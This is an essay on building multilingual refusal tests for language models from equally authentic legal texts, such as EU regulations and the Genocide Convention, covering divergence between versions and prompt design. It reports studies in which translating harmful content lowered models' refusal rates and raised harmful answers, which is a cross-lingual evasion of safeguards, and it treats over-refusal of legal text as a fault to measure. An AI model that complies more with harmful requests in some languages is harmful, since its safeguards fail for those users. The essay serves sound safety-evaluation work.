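The rule that no language version is the original therefore concerns only legal authority, and one version may still have been translated from another. The Finnish version of the EU's restrictions on explosive chemicals is very probably a translation from English, so features of the translation could still cause a difference in how often models refuse in the two languages.

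Canadian statutes largely avoid this problem because drafters write both versions together, so neither has to follow the other's wording. But the statutes exist only in English and French, which models handle very well, so any gap in refusals between them is likely to be small. A tester looking for larger gaps has to accept translated texts.

### Which texts qualify

The table below sorts the most tempting official texts by which of their versions have equal force.

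| Material | Versions with equal legal force |
|---|---|
| EU regulations and directives | All 24 official languages, though many acts from before 2022 have no Irish version |
| European Commission decisions addressed to one company | Usually none; only the version in the company's language is authentic |
| EU court judgments | Usually none; only the version in the language of the case is authentic |
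| Genocide Convention (1948) | Chinese, English, French, Russian, Spanish |
| UN disability convention (2006) | Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian, Spanish |
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) | None under the rules for treaties |
| Swiss federal statutes | German, French, Italian |
| Canadian federal statutes | English, French |
| South African constitution (1996) | None; the English text prevails |

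EU regulations and directives offer the most languages, but testers need to use the versions published in the EU's Official Journal, which are the authentic ones. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, offers consolidated texts that merge an act with its later amendments. These are easier to read but have no legal effect.

The tester should also check for corrections. In *On Air Media* the Court held that when the Commission corrects one language version of a regulation, the correction applies from the date the regulation first took effect. The Romanian text in that case had been wrong for more than six years. Anyone who tests a model on an uncorrected version is therefore using wording that now counts as wrong from the start.

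Decisions need more care than regulations because their authentic languages depend on whom they address. A decision addressed to all the member states, like the one about butter, is authentic in every official language, but one addressed to a single company is authentic only in that company's language, even though Commission staff usually prepare it in English. *Multilingualism and multijuralism* quotes William Robinson, an expert on EU drafting, on the odd result that the authentic version too often needs correcting because of translation mistakes, while the English version does not.

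A translation can also be the authentic text of an EU court judgment. The judges deliberate and draft in French, and if the language of the case is different, translators then produce the authentic version in that language. When a reader later asked what certain pronouns in an English judgment referred to, the Court of Justice of the European Union answered by analysing the grammar of the English text, because English had been the language of the case. *CJEU Case Law as a Source of Law in National Courts* (Derlén, 2024) found that national judges' awareness of these rules varied in cases from England, Denmark, Germany and Sweden.

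The Court's formal opinions are a small exception that a tester could use, because they are authentic in all the official languages. Governments and EU institutions can ask for one on whether a planned international agreement is compatible with the EU treaties. These opinions are long, technical and few, so they could only supplement a test set.

**UN treaties.** Each treaty has a clause naming its authentic languages, and the list can differ from the UN's current six. Article X of the Genocide Convention (United Nations, 1951) names Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. Arabic is missing because it became an official language of the General Assembly only in 1973. An Arabic version exists, but a tester who compares it with the English one is comparing a translation with an authentic text. Later treaties usually include Arabic. *Article 50* of the disability convention (United Nations)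 and *Article 21* of the convention on the ozone layer (UNEP, 1985) both list it.

The Genocide Convention also shows that authentic status does not guarantee quality. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Sixth Committee* (the General Assembly's legal committee), China asked the UN in 1951 to revise the Chinese text to match the other authentic texts better. In reply, the Secretary-General cited Article X, under which the existing Chinese text was already equally authentic. It therefore had full legal force, even though China considered it a poor match for the others.

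The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a General Assembly resolution, not a treaty. States did not sign or ratify it, it has no clause on authentic texts, and Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not apply to it. It is still probably the most tempting text for a multilingual test, because it is short, well known and available from the UN's human rights office in more than 500 languages, including many that models know poorly. Most of those versions are translations by governments, charities, volunteers and others. They are useful for the kind of translated tests that researchers already run, but they don't have equal legal force.

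Switzerland's Federal Publications Act makes only the German, French and Italian versions of federal statutes equally binding. The government also publishes particularly important acts in Romansh, but these translations don't have that status. Barmettler's voting experiment included Romansh, so anyone repeating it with statutes would have to drop Romansh or treat it separately.

South Africa's constitution would allow testing in languages such as Zulu and Xhosa, which have few equally authentic texts. It exists in 11 official languages but provides that the English text prevails if the versions are inconsistent.

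Sorting by status removes most of the languages in which researchers have found the largest refusal gaps. None of the qualifying texts in the table exists in Somali, Yoruba, Twi or Kannada. Of the remaining languages, Maltese and Irish are probably the closest a tester can get to one that models handle poorly.

### Ready-made collections

A tester also has to match each provision with its counterpart in the other languages, which is called alignment. People can do this by hand for a small test. The UN office in Geneva has published an aligned text of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (2023), with each English line followed by the Chinese. Both language versions are authentic.

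EUR-Lex is almost as convenient, because the versions of an EU act share the same article numbers and the site can display up to three languages side by side. Each act also has a CELEX number that is the same in every language. In 32019R1148, the number of the 2019 regulation on explosive chemicals, 3 stands for legislation, 2019 is the year, R stands for regulation and 1148 is the act's own number. Directives have an L and decisions a D, so a tester can select regulations and directives and set the decisions aside for checking.

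For larger tests, researchers have already done much of this work in two collections. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre built JRC-Acquis, first released in 2006, from the body of EU law that applies in the member states. Its third version has about 460,000 texts and around a billion words. It covers 22 languages, with roughly 21,000 texts in each, but lacks Irish and Croatian. Software aligned the texts by paragraph for all 231 pairs of languages. Many of these paragraphs contain a single sentence or less, so a tester may have to join several to get a complete provision. The tester should also check that the software matched the paragraphs correctly.

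MultiEURLEX, which Ilias Chalkidis and colleagues released in 2021, has 65,000 EU laws in up to 23 languages, again without Irish. They built it to test whether a model trained to classify laws by topic in one language could do so in others. Its topic labels would help a tester find provisions on explosives, drugs or weapons, along with harmless ones for comparison. However, it aligns only whole documents, so the tester would have to extract the matching articles. It also has fewer laws in the languages of countries that joined the EU later, since many older acts were never translated into them.

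Neither MultiEURLEX nor JRC-Acquis is an official publication, and both include acts that the EU has since amended, corrected or repealed. A tester can use them to find candidate texts, but should take the final wording from the Official Journal. Testers also need EUR-Lex for recent laws, because MultiEURLEX ends in 2016 and JRC-Acquis ends earlier. Neither includes the regulation on explosive chemicals, for example.

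## What legal equivalence means, and how often versions diverge

The rules for treaties, EU law and Canadian statutes require courts to treat several language versions as one law. They don't guarantee that readers of the Finnish and Portuguese versions of a regulation will understand it the same way. Most scholars who write about legal equivalence think it can coexist with real differences in meaning, but they disagree about how deep the differences go and whether courts can make them harmless.

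### Equal effect in court

Šarcevic's *Legal Translation and Translation Theory* says the law presumes that all authentic versions are equal in meaning, effect and intent. The lawmaker's intention matters most, followed by equal legal effect and then equal meaning. Lawyers admit that parallel texts rarely achieve equal meaning, so no one expects translators to produce it, but translators do have to produce a text that leads to the same results when courts apply it.

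This is a sensible standard for legislation, because its main readers are judges, who can look at the other versions, earlier judgments and the purpose of the law. But two versions may have the same effect only because judges know how to reconcile them, which a model that reads one version at a time can't do.

Judges sometimes don't reconcile the language versions. Šarcevic describes a 1979 case in which the English version of a Canadian transport order excused a carrier for losses caused by an "act of God", a common-law term. The French version used *cas fortuit ou de force majeure*, a term from Quebec's civil law that covers some events the English one doesn't. After a truck hit a locomotive, the Quebec court followed the French version and excused the railway, although the accident wouldn't have been an act of God in a common-law province.

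Legal terms get their meaning from a legal system, so Šarcevic expects versions to match best when they all belong to the same system, as in Switzerland, Belgium and Finland. Canada has two legal systems, and treaties and EU law draw on many.

Canadian statutes are co-drafted, so they lack the marks of translation. But Šarcevic adds that Canada tolerates considerable differences of style in the French versions, while the Swiss coordinate their three versions as closely as possible. The two Canadian versions may therefore differ more in wording, which complicates the case for using them as test material. For a test in German, French and Italian, Swiss federal statutes are probably better matched.

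Equal legal effect is close to what a tester needs when the model must apply a rule to facts. It is much less useful for a refusal test, because the model may react to a passage's wording regardless of its legal effect.

### Equal status

Bajčić (2020) points out in *Linguistic Comparison within CJEU's Decision-Making* that scholars use "equally authentic" in two senses. Some take it to imply that the versions have the same meaning, others only that they have the same legal status. According to Bajčić, the legal scholar Janny Leung holds the second view and thinks we can't reasonably assume that authentic texts match in their information, social and emotional content, style or habitual combinations of words.

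This list raises a concern for a refusal test because safety training can turn harmless phrases into refusal triggers, and those phrases are a matter of style and habitual wording.

Better translators wouldn't eliminate these discrepancies. *Multilingualism, Divergent Authentic Versions of a Legal Rule and Legitimate Expectations* (Mańko, 2016) cites Doczekalska's argument that they are inevitable because languages differ in syntax, grammar and semantics. Mańko adds that lawyers in each country interpret a text in light of their own legal culture.

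He compares two versions of an EU wine regulation to show how far the wording can differ. The English version prohibits the listed processes by default, and none of them "shall be authorized unless" the producer meets certain conditions. The German version allows a producer to use any of them, but only once and in the right wine-growing zone.

Hans Röser, a German winemaker, enriched fermenting grape must with concentrate from Italian grapes and sold it as *Federweißer*, which people drink before it finishes fermenting. He argued that the German text covered only products on their way to becoming table wine. The Court of Justice agreed that the German text was unclear, but held that the English, French and Italian versions were clear and that his conduct broke the rule.

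It is an open question whether a model would react differently to a prohibition and a permission. But a tester who relied on the legal status of the two texts wouldn't notice this difference between them.

### Is exact translation possible at all?

The American philosopher W.V.O. Quine raised a more radical doubt, known as the indeterminacy of translation. In *Word and Object* (1960), he argued that people could write different manuals for translating one language into another that all fit everything speakers are disposed to say, yet contradict one another. No fact about the speakers' behaviour would show which manual was right.

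*Interpretation in EU Multilingual Law* (Bahanov, 2022) applies Quine's argument to legislation. If Quine is right, there is no objective test for the single best Bulgarian rendering of an English article, so the EU can't be sure that all 24 versions have the same meaning. Bahanov quotes Elina Paunio, who calls the equivalence of EU texts "visual". The versions have paragraphs and headings in the same places, but this doesn't show that they mean the same thing.

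Bahanov argues that translation is only partly impossible, because all languages describe the same world and all legal systems regulate broadly similar relations between people. One of his examples is a European Parliament decision on the immunity of a Portuguese member. The English version refers to a "civil indictment", which doesn't exist in Bulgarian law. People in Bulgaria bring insult and defamation cases by "private complaint" instead, and the Bulgarian version uses that term. Bahanov considers the two terms partially equivalent.

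Quine's argument applies to every multilingual test, including those that use ordinary translations, so it gives no reason to avoid legal texts in particular. A controlled experiment can use imperfect translations as long as the remaining differences are small and unrelated to the outcome. If some provisions sound slightly harsher in Finnish and others in Portuguese, the differences add noise but tend to cancel out over many provisions. But a Finnish version that is harsher throughout can by itself create a gap in refusal rates. For example, "indictment" sounds more serious than "complaint". One such mismatch would have little effect on the results, but a hundred in the same direction would bias them.

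### Can courts supply the missing meaning?

A standard reply to this scepticism is that EU concepts are autonomous. A term in EU law has its own meaning, independent of what the same word means in French or Polish law, so the Court of Justice can fix one meaning for all the versions. According to Van der Jeught, most legal scholars who have studied the problem take roughly this view. They think that no legal rule is fully predictable anyway, and that trust in the Court leads to an acceptable answer for every version.

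A dispute over boats in Denmark shows why this is a poor answer for a tester, though it may be a good one for a legal system. EU law exempted the letting of land and buildings from value added tax, but not the letting of "premises and sites for parking vehicles". Mańko explains that the English, French and German words for "vehicles" can include boats and aircraft, while the Danish word covers only land transport on wheels. A company that rented out berths in a Danish marina argued that boats were not vehicles. The Court acknowledged that the versions differed, looked to the purpose of the exemption, and ruled that "vehicles" includes boats.

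After that ruling, the Danish and English provisions had the same legal meaning, but the Danish word still didn't ordinarily cover a boat. A model could therefore conclude from the Danish text as written that the berths were exempt and from the English that they were taxable. It would look inconsistent even if it had read both texts carefully. Paunio, again as quoted by Bahanov, says that when the Court chooses between diverging versions it has to "create a new meaning" for at least one language. The model may never have seen the judgment that contains that meaning.

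The Court also settles meanings only when someone brings it a dispute. Van der Jeught notes that EU law is applied mostly by national courts, whose judges work mainly in their own language and are unlikely to notice every inconsistency.

### What divergences look like

The table gives the wording in five cases. In the first, *LaGrand*, the court reconciled the texts by the method for treaties. In the third, *Daoust*, the court used the method for Canadian statutes.

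| Provision | One version | Another version | Meaning the court adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute of the International Court of Justice, Article 41 | English: measures which "ought to be taken" | French: measures that "doivent être prises" (must be taken) | The measures are binding |
| World trade rules on government purchasing (GATT 1994, Article III:8(a)) | English: "governmental purposes" | French: "besoins"; Spanish: "necesidades" (needs) | Needs |
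| Canadian money laundering offence | English: a list of acts ending "or otherwise deals with" | French: the list without that phrase | The narrower French meaning |
| EU directive on keeping calves | English: "tethers" | Dutch: "kettingen" (chains) | Any kind of tether |
| EU regulation on state aid | English: firms that have existed for "less than three years" | Romanian: a phrase meaning "at least three years" | Less than three years |

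In the second case, the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which hears appeals in trade disputes, had to interpret "purposes" in a case about renewable energy in Canada. The English word can mean either a government's aims or its needs, and a programme that buys electricity to encourage clean energy could serve a government's aims without meeting its needs. Prieto Ramos and Morales (2025) recount in *Interlinguistic Concordance in International Adjudication* that the Appellate Body found that the French and Spanish words correspond closely to "needs" and don't include the idea of an aim. It therefore read "purposes" as needs, the only sense that fitted all three versions.

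Here, comparing the versions cleared up an ambiguity. A model that had only the English text would have to guess the meaning, and if it guessed "aims", its verdict would differ from the one it gave in French. That difference would come from an ambiguous English word, so it would not show that the model applies rules less reliably in English.

The Romanian text contained a simpler error. The regulation exempts young firms from one of the tests for being a business in difficulty, so that they can still receive aid, but the Romanian version exempted long-established firms instead. If a model summarised the Romanian and English versions faithfully, its summaries would contradict each other, and anyone who assumed the texts matched would blame the model.

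All five divergences could change a model's verdict on a set of facts, but they seem unlikely to cause a refusal. A model willing to summarise a rule on tying up calves will presumably do so whether the text mentions ropes or chains. Courts have no reason to discuss the differences most likely to affect refusals. For example, one version of a drugs law might use a technical name for a substance and another a familiar one. The law is the same, but the second version may look much more like a dangerous request. Testers who count refusals therefore have to look for such differences themselves, although the case law on divergence can teach a lot to those who compare verdicts.

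### How often versions diverge

Schilling (2010), in *Beyond Multilingualism*, says it is "quite common" for equally authentic versions of an EU law to have different meanings when read on their own, and blames both translators' mistakes and politicians' tricks. Mańko quotes an experienced lawyer-linguist (one of the EU staff who check the versions against each other) from the same article, who says that long EU texts quite regularly contain at least one significant divergence between at least two versions.

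The lawyer-linguist's description is compatible with a very low rate of divergence between any two versions of a provision. Twenty-four versions form 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs, so a regulation with 100 provisions has 27,600 pairs that ought to match. If one version gets one provision wrong and the rest agree, the regulation still fits the description, but only 23 of those pairs diverge, which is less than 0.1%.

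Prieto Ramos and Pacho Aljanati provide the best-known counts of court decisions that compare language versions. They searched the decisions of three courts for phrases such as "language version" and "French text", then checked whether each decision they found actually compared versions. For the EU, they examined the reasons for comparison only in decisions from July 2013 to July 2016.

| Court | Decisions | Decisions that openly compare versions | Comparisons about a divergence | Divergence as a share of all decisions |
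|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice, 1947–2016 | 163 | 19 (11.66%) | 18 | 11.04% |
| WTO Appellate Body, 1995–2016 | 137 | 37 (27.01%) | 9 | 6.57% |
| EU courts, 1954–2016 | 16,327 | 510 (3.12%) | Not examined | Not examined |
| EU courts, 2013–2016 | 2,785 | 100 (3.59%) | 76 | 2.73% |

For several reasons, the figures in the last column don't measure how often legal texts diverge. If they did, the treaties before the International Court of Justice would diverge four times as often as EU law. That is hard to believe, because EU law has four times as many languages and relies on hurried translation.

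These figures are shares of court decisions, not of provisions. One decision may involve dozens of provisions, and most provisions never reach a court. Those that do are often there because someone doubts what they mean, so their language versions probably diverge more often than usual. But no one counts divergences that the parties and judges miss, or that the judges notice but don't mention. The first bias would make divergence look more common than it is and the second less common, and no one knows which is larger.

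The figures also depend on who has a reason to compare versions. At the WTO, the parties started the comparison in 20 of the 37 cases. They look for a version that supports their argument because large sums can be at stake and there are only three languages to search. In 28 cases, the comparison supported an interpretation and didn't concern a divergence. Comparisons appeared in 7.4% of the EU court rulings that national courts requested on the meaning of EU law, but in only 1.8% of the cases brought directly to the EU courts.

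The share of EU court decisions that compared language versions was about the same in 2013–2016 as over the whole period, even though the number of languages grew from 4 to 24 and the number of possible pairs from 6 to 276. Prieto Ramos and Pacho Aljanati suggest that each new language increases the risk of divergence but also makes a full comparison less practical, so the two effects may offset each other. If so, the share mostly reflects how much comparison the courts can manage.

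### What goes wrong, and in which languages

Prieto Ramos and Morales extended the counts to the end of 2020. Of 7,117 EU judgments since 2013, 246 compared language versions, and 179 of those (2.5% of the total) dealt with a divergence. At the WTO, the number of reports that compared versions rose by one, to 38 of 148, and the number of divergences stayed at nine.

They also recorded which languages the EU judgments mentioned. French came up in 155 of the 246, English in 145 and German in 132. Finnish came up in 26, Latvian in 10, Maltese in 3 and Irish in none, partly because most EU acts had no Irish version at the time. Only 26 judgments referred to all 24 languages, usually with a general formula. The courts have therefore hardly checked the EU languages that models are likely to handle worst. If a tester finds no reported divergence in the Maltese version of a regulation, that is almost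 no evidence that it matches the other versions.

The researchers traced 160 of the 179 divergences to translation problems. The Court acknowledged this in only 12 cases, and the researchers inferred the rest from its reasoning, so the total is open to argument. They classified 98 of the problems as inaccurate meaning, 21 as wrong terminology, 27 as words that a translator had added or left out without reason, and 5 as translations that gave the opposite meaning.

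Some of these differences are slight. The English, French, Spanish and Italian versions of a directive on long-term residents required applicants to have enough "resources", while the Dutch and German versions used words closer to "income". A person supported by a relative might have resources without income. In another case, some versions required that a substance would *probably* affect the environment, while others required only that it *could*. That difference might matter in a refusal test as well as in court, since a substance that probably does harm sounds worse than one that might.

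A tester may catch some of these errors by checking a doubtful version against several others. The Court does something similar, and in 44 of the 179 judgments it relied on the fact that most versions supported one reading. This check can fail when an error in one version is copied into most of the others. The English version of an older tax directive used the word "customer" by mistake, and the mistake spread to many other languages because translators later worked from the English.

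By contrast, Prieto Ramos and Morales found no evidence that translation errors caused any of the nine WTO divergences. They describe such cases as "false alerts", in which a party made an issue of a superficial difference. The English, French and Spanish texts of the WTO agreements therefore seem well matched, at least in the passages that have been disputed. Unfortunately, trade rules contain little that a model is likely to refuse.

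Corrections to published laws give a rough idea of how often language versions diverge, without relying on lawsuits. In a 2026 article in Comparative Law and Language, Van der Jeught cites research finding that corrections accounted for 40% of the consolidated versions of EU directives and 36% of those of regulations. Almost all of these corrections fixed one or more particular language versions. This suggests that mistakes in a single language are much more common than the court figures imply. However, the 40% can't be read as the share of directives with a serious error, because many corrections are trivial and a law that has never been amended or corrected has no consolidated version to count.

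### May a reader rely on one version?

A model that receives only the Dutch version of a law is in much the same position as Dirk Endendijk, a Dutch farmer who tied up calves with rope. The authorities prosecuted him under Dutch rules based on the calves directive in the table. He pointed out that the Dutch version of the directive mentioned chains, but the Court of Justice replied that other versions used a more general word and that a calf is tethered whatever it is tied with. The Dutch court then had to find him guilty, though it imposed no penalty. The EU didn't correct the Dutch text until seven years after the Court's ruling.

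People have a right to EU law in their own language but can't fully rely on it, which Van der Jeught calls the multilingualism paradox. A missing version even protects people better than a faulty one. When Czech authorities fined the wine importer Skoma-Lux under a regulation that the EU hadn't yet officially published in Czech, the Court held that they couldn't enforce the regulation against the company, even though it could have read an unofficial Czech translation. Endendijk, by contrast, had an official version in his own language but couldn't rely on it.

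Scholars have proposed several remedies. Mańko would let people cite the authentic version in their own language in their defense, especially in tax, customs and criminal cases. Van der Jeught would have the Court of Justice keep one interpretation for everyone, but let national judges spare those who acted in good faith. Schilling would weigh the reader's trust against equal treatment in each case, since people in different countries would otherwise live under different rules. In the long term, Schilling would have only one authentic version of each law, but then EU law would no longer provide equally authentic texts for testing AI models.

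Michal Bobek considered protecting readers only when a reasonably careful person wouldn't have noticed a problem, but saw that this would be hard to apply, because an error that is glaring to one reader may seem trivial to another. Van der Jeught's discussion of the Romanian companies supports this objection. A reader might have found it odd that the rules favoured old firms in difficulty over new ones, yet the Court treated the wording as clear.

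A tester can judge a model's answer against the text it was given or against the law, and the two standards can conflict. If a model reads the Dutch text and answers that a rope is not a chain, it is faithful to the text but wrong about the law. To get the law right, it would have to answer that the rule covers ropes too, which goes beyond the text. When the task is to summarise a provision, faithfulness to the supplied text is surely the fairer standard. When the task is to apply a rule, a tester should choose provisions for which both standards give the same answer.

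### What a tester may assume

These positions justify presuming that two equally authentic versions state the same rule, but not treating them as identical test items. A tester can't presume as much about a new translation. People drafted and checked the authentic versions to make them agree, and lawyers with opposing interests have sometimes searched them for differences. Testers still have to check each provision, because a regulation whose versions match well overall can contain an article that means the opposite in Romanian.

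For the article on explosive chemicals, a tester would look for official corrections and for judgments that discuss its wording. People who know both languages and some law should then compare the versions, preferably before anyone has seen the model's answers, so that a surprising result doesn't influence what they count as a divergence. They should look for differences in tone, detail and vocabulary as well as in the rule itself. If the Finnish version uses "bombs" where the Portuguese uses "explosive devices", a tester should record the difference even though a lawyer may see no problem with it.

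Comparing every version with every other would take 276 comparisons per provision. Comparing each with the English takes only 23, but small differences from the English can add up to a larger one between, say, Finnish and Portuguese. A test in only a few languages can compare every pair directly. Choosing suitable provisions can also reduce the work. Šarcevic observes that most disputes over differing versions turn on terminology, so an article that lists chemicals by name and concentration is probably less likely to diverge than one that depends on a word like "vehicle".

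## Turning a legal provision into a test prompt

Even when the language versions of a provision match, a tester has to tell the model what to do with it. There is no established procedure for this, so testers have to draw on related experiments. The tester chooses a treaty or law, picks provisions from it, writes a task instruction, assembles the prompt and adds controls.

Article II of the United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948) is a convenient example. It defines genocide as any of five acts committed with intent to destroy all or part of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. The acts are killing members of the group, seriously harming them, imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group, preventing births, and forcibly transferring children to another group. A test prompt could ask a model to explain the article to a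 student, which it should be willing to do in any language.

### Choosing the treaty and the exact text

The treaty determines which languages the tester can compare. The Genocide Convention's five authentic languages (Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish) give ten pairs. The tester can add the Arabic version but should report it separately, since it is only a translation.

For authentic Arabic, the tester could use the *Rome Statute* (1998), the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. It is equally authentic in Arabic and the same five languages, and its Article 6 repeats the definition of genocide almost word for word. If a model explains one Arabic text and refuses the other, the wording is a more likely cause than the language. The tester should also check the Statute for later corrections because, according to *Part 13 Final Clauses*, a commentary on its language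 clause, the treaty's complexity and the haste of the conference made some errors inevitable.

The Chinese text of the Genocide Convention needs particular care because China's complaint about the original led to a second version. According to *The Development of Chinese International Law Terms* (1968), the most important change was to the word for genocide. The original term, *wei-hai chung-tsu*, literally means to harm or destroy racial groups. The new one, *ts'an-hai jen-ch'ün*, means to ruthlessly harm or destroy human groups.

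The UN General Assembly's *Request of the Government of China for Revision of the Chinese Text* (1952) records that the UN's language staff considered the changes purely linguistic, but the harsher word could still affect a model's answers. Its *Correction of the Chinese text of the Convention* (1952) asked states to accept or object to the new text. It didn't automatically replace the old text, so a tester has to check which version a website reproduces.

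The text must also be free of copying errors. For example, the United Nations treaty database has a scan of a 1950 booklet, and text-recognition software can turn much of its Russian into Latin letters while leaving the English almost intact. Pasting this text into prompts would create a difference between the Russian and English results that has nothing to do with safety training.

One article can't provide a meaningful refusal rate, so a test would need dozens of provisions. The Genocide Convention has only a few that mention grave acts. The Rome Statute's long lists of crimes against humanity and war crimes would supply many more. The United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), which bans torture and slavery, is another source, and the UN office in Geneva has an aligned English and Chinese text.

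### Finding provisions that a model might refuse

If a model refuses nothing in any language, its refusal gap is zero, but this doesn't show how it would treat harder material. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 1,652 paragraphs from Swiss criminal judgments in English, French and German. When the prompt didn't state the user's profession, Llama 3.1 refused between 12.5% and 25.6% of the paragraphs, depending on the language. Qwen 3 refused at most 0.2%, or about three paragraphs, which is far too few to compare languages. The researchers say the lack of refusals weakened their analysis.

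A test can also fail because the model refuses nearly everything. GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97% of the harmful prompts in every language combination that Zhou and colleagues tried, which left almost no room for refusal rates to differ. Prompts based on legal texts are unlikely to be refused this often.

Definitions of serious crimes are good candidates because they name grave acts without explaining how to commit them. Article II, for example, mentions killing people and taking children by force, and this wording might trigger an over-refusal.

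Article II may still be too easy, because a strong model may explain it every time in all five languages. There seem to be no published figures on how often models refuse to explain it. The tester could make the task harder by asking for a fictional example of each act, but a refusal would then be easier to defend, and if reasonable people can disagree about whether the model should comply, the tester no longer knows which answer is wrong.

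It is better to try a large pool of provisions first and keep those that the model sometimes refuses, but this can create a false gap between languages. Suppose a model refuses each of 200 provisions 10% of the time in both English and French. One English run will produce about 20 refusals. If the tester keeps only those 20 and tries them in French, the model will refuse about two. The refusal rate then seems to be 100% in English and 10% in French, although the model treats the two languages identically.

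To avoid this, the tester should keep a provision if the model refused it in any of the languages, then discard those answers and collect new ones in every language. The tester should also repeat the selection for each model, since provisions that are useful for testing Llama may be useless for testing Qwen.

The language versions of a chosen provision may still differ in tone. The first act in Article II is "killing" in English, *meurtre* (murder) in French and *matanza* (killing or slaughter) in Spanish. It makes more sense to keep the official text and use a control to test the effect of such a word than to replace it, because the edited text would no longer be authentic.

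### The task instruction

The instruction is the weakest part of the design because, unlike the legal text, it has no official versions. If the tester translates "Explain this article to a student", the translation could again cause any difference between the model's responses across languages.

Translating an instruction can change whether a model follows it. *Imperative Interference* (2026) measured how well four models followed the same instructions in English, Mandarin, French and Spanish. Claude Haiku always followed one instruction in English and never in Mandarin, while Gemini did the opposite with the same translation. On another instruction, Haiku scored 0.50 in English and 1.00 in Mandarin. The Mandarin version put the word for "prefer" in bold, which cleared up an ambiguity in the English.

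Kucherenko and colleagues' study has the same weakness. They used DeepL to translate a sentence about the user's job at a supreme court. Adding this sentence raised Apertus's refusal rate by 18 points in French but by less than 2 in German. The gap may reflect a real difference between the languages, but differences between the two translations could also have caused it.

The tester could write the instruction in English for every prompt and attach the Chinese, English, French, Russian or Spanish text of Article II. The instruction would then need no translation, so it couldn't be mistranslated. But only the prompt with the English article would be entirely in one language, which might give English an advantage or a disadvantage.

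Two studies offer limited evidence that mixing languages affects how well models perform tasks, but neither measured refusals. In *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models short tasks in which the instruction, the source text and the required answer could each be in English, Spanish or Chinese. The models fully succeeded 82.9% of the time when all three languages matched and 79.5% when only the instruction was in a different language. In *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), which asked two models to predict people's emotional reactions, English instructions worked best, and matching the instruction to the language of the data didn't help.

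A simple solution is to leave the English article out of the main comparison. For the four remaining languages, every prompt then has an English instruction and a non-English text. But this test is slightly artificial, since a Russian student would probably ask in Russian.

In each language, native speakers could write several instructions from a short description of the task (for example, a student needs the article explained in plain language) without seeing one another's sentences. Zhan and colleagues similarly wrote their English and Chinese items from one specification instead of translating either.

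With five instructions per language, the tester can see how much the wording matters. Suppose refusal rates range from 4% to 12% across the five French instructions and from 5% to 11% across the five Spanish ones. A test with only one instruction per language might have found a gap of seven points in either direction. Averaging over the five removes much of this accidental variation, but not a consistent difference, such as French speakers tending to write more formal instructions.

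A minimal instruction, such as the single word "Explain", leaves little to translate, and the tester could also send the article alone. But the model then has to guess whether the user wants the article translated, summarised or something else, and it may ask. If the tester counts any answer that doesn't advance the user's goal as a refusal, those guesses could affect the refusal rate. A text about killing may also look more suspicious with no mention of a student.

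Independently written instructions are probably best for the main test because they are closest to how people use models. The tester can then repeat it with a fixed English instruction. If a gap between Russian and French appears in both versions, the instruction is unlikely to be the cause.

### Changing the language of one part at a time

To find out how much of a gap between languages comes from the instruction, the tester has to vary the instruction's language separately from the provision's. In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues separately varied the language of the request and of the harmful content in harmful prompts. They used English, Chinese and Spanish for each, which made nine combinations, and kept any other words in the sentence in English.

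Google's translation software translated each part of the sentence separately. The researchers began with 300 harmful prompts and analysed 190. They kept a prompt only if language models agreed on where to divide the sentence and accepted all nine versions as faithful to the original.

The main comparison was between two versions of the same prompt, one with only the request translated and one with only the harmful content translated, both into the same language.

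| Model | Refused when all in English | Extra refusals with the request in Spanish, not the content | Extra refusals with the request in Chinese, not the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | 5.3 points | 5.3 points |
| DeepSeek | 97.4% | 5.3 points | −0.5 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5% | 0.5 points | 1.6 points |
| Mistral Small 4 | 88.4% | 13.7 points | 2.6 points |

Only Mistral's Spanish result remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Mistral refused 28 prompts only when the request was the part in Spanish, and 2 only when the harmful content was the part in Spanish. Prompts with the harmful content in Spanish also got more harmful answers, by 11.1 points, so the drop in refusals wasn't just due to confused replies.

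Putting the harmful content in Chinese lowered Gemini's refusal rate by an estimated 8.3 points, averaged over the languages of the request. Putting it in Spanish lowered Gemini's rate by 6.7 points and DeepSeek's by 6.3. Translating the request, averaged over the languages of the content, had no detected effect on either model.

This is encouraging for a legal test, because the provision corresponds to the harmful content and is the part with official versions. But the harmful content was also longer, averaging about 14 characters in Chinese versus 5 for the request, so the amount of translated text may explain some of the difference. The study's 50 harmless prompts are more relevant to a legal test, which measures over-refusal. The same comparisons on these prompts found no clear effect in any of the four models, but the estimates ranged from −8 to 6 points, so the sample was too small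 to rule out an effect.

The method is easy to adapt to Article II. Let R(i, p) be the refusal rate with the instruction in language i and the provision in language p, averaged over many provisions like Article II. With French (F) and Spanish (S), there are four combinations, and the tester can calculate two effects:

provision effect = ½ [R(F, F) − R(F, S) + R(S, F) − R(S, S)]

instruction effect = ½ [R(F, F) − R(S, F) + R(F, S) − R(S, S)]

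An ordinary test uses only the prompts entirely in French or entirely in Spanish, so it measures R(F, F) − R(S, S), which is the sum of the two effects. Suppose the model refuses 12% of the all-French prompts and 4% of the all-Spanish ones, a gap of 8 points. If it refuses 10% with a French instruction and a Spanish provision, and 6% with the reverse, the provision accounts for 2 points of the gap and the instruction, which has no official version, accounts for 6.

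### Assembling the prompt

The prompt should contain as little unofficial text as possible. To identify the passage as part of a treaty, the tester can copy the title and article number from the treaty's text in the same language. The tester should do this in every language or in none, because a model may be more likely to explain a passage about killing when the prompt identifies it as law.

Many tests also use a system prompt, a general instruction that the model receives before the user's message. Zhou and colleagues used an English one throughout. In a legal test, a system prompt would add more text that has no official version, so the tester should leave it out, as Zhan and colleagues did.

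The tester should specify the language of the answer, especially when the instruction and provision are in different languages. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the answer's language affected the success rate more than the language of the instruction or the source text. The models succeeded 81.9% of the time when they had to answer in English, 71.1% in Spanish and 70.6% in Chinese. Changing the language of the instruction changed the success rate by less than 2 percentage points.

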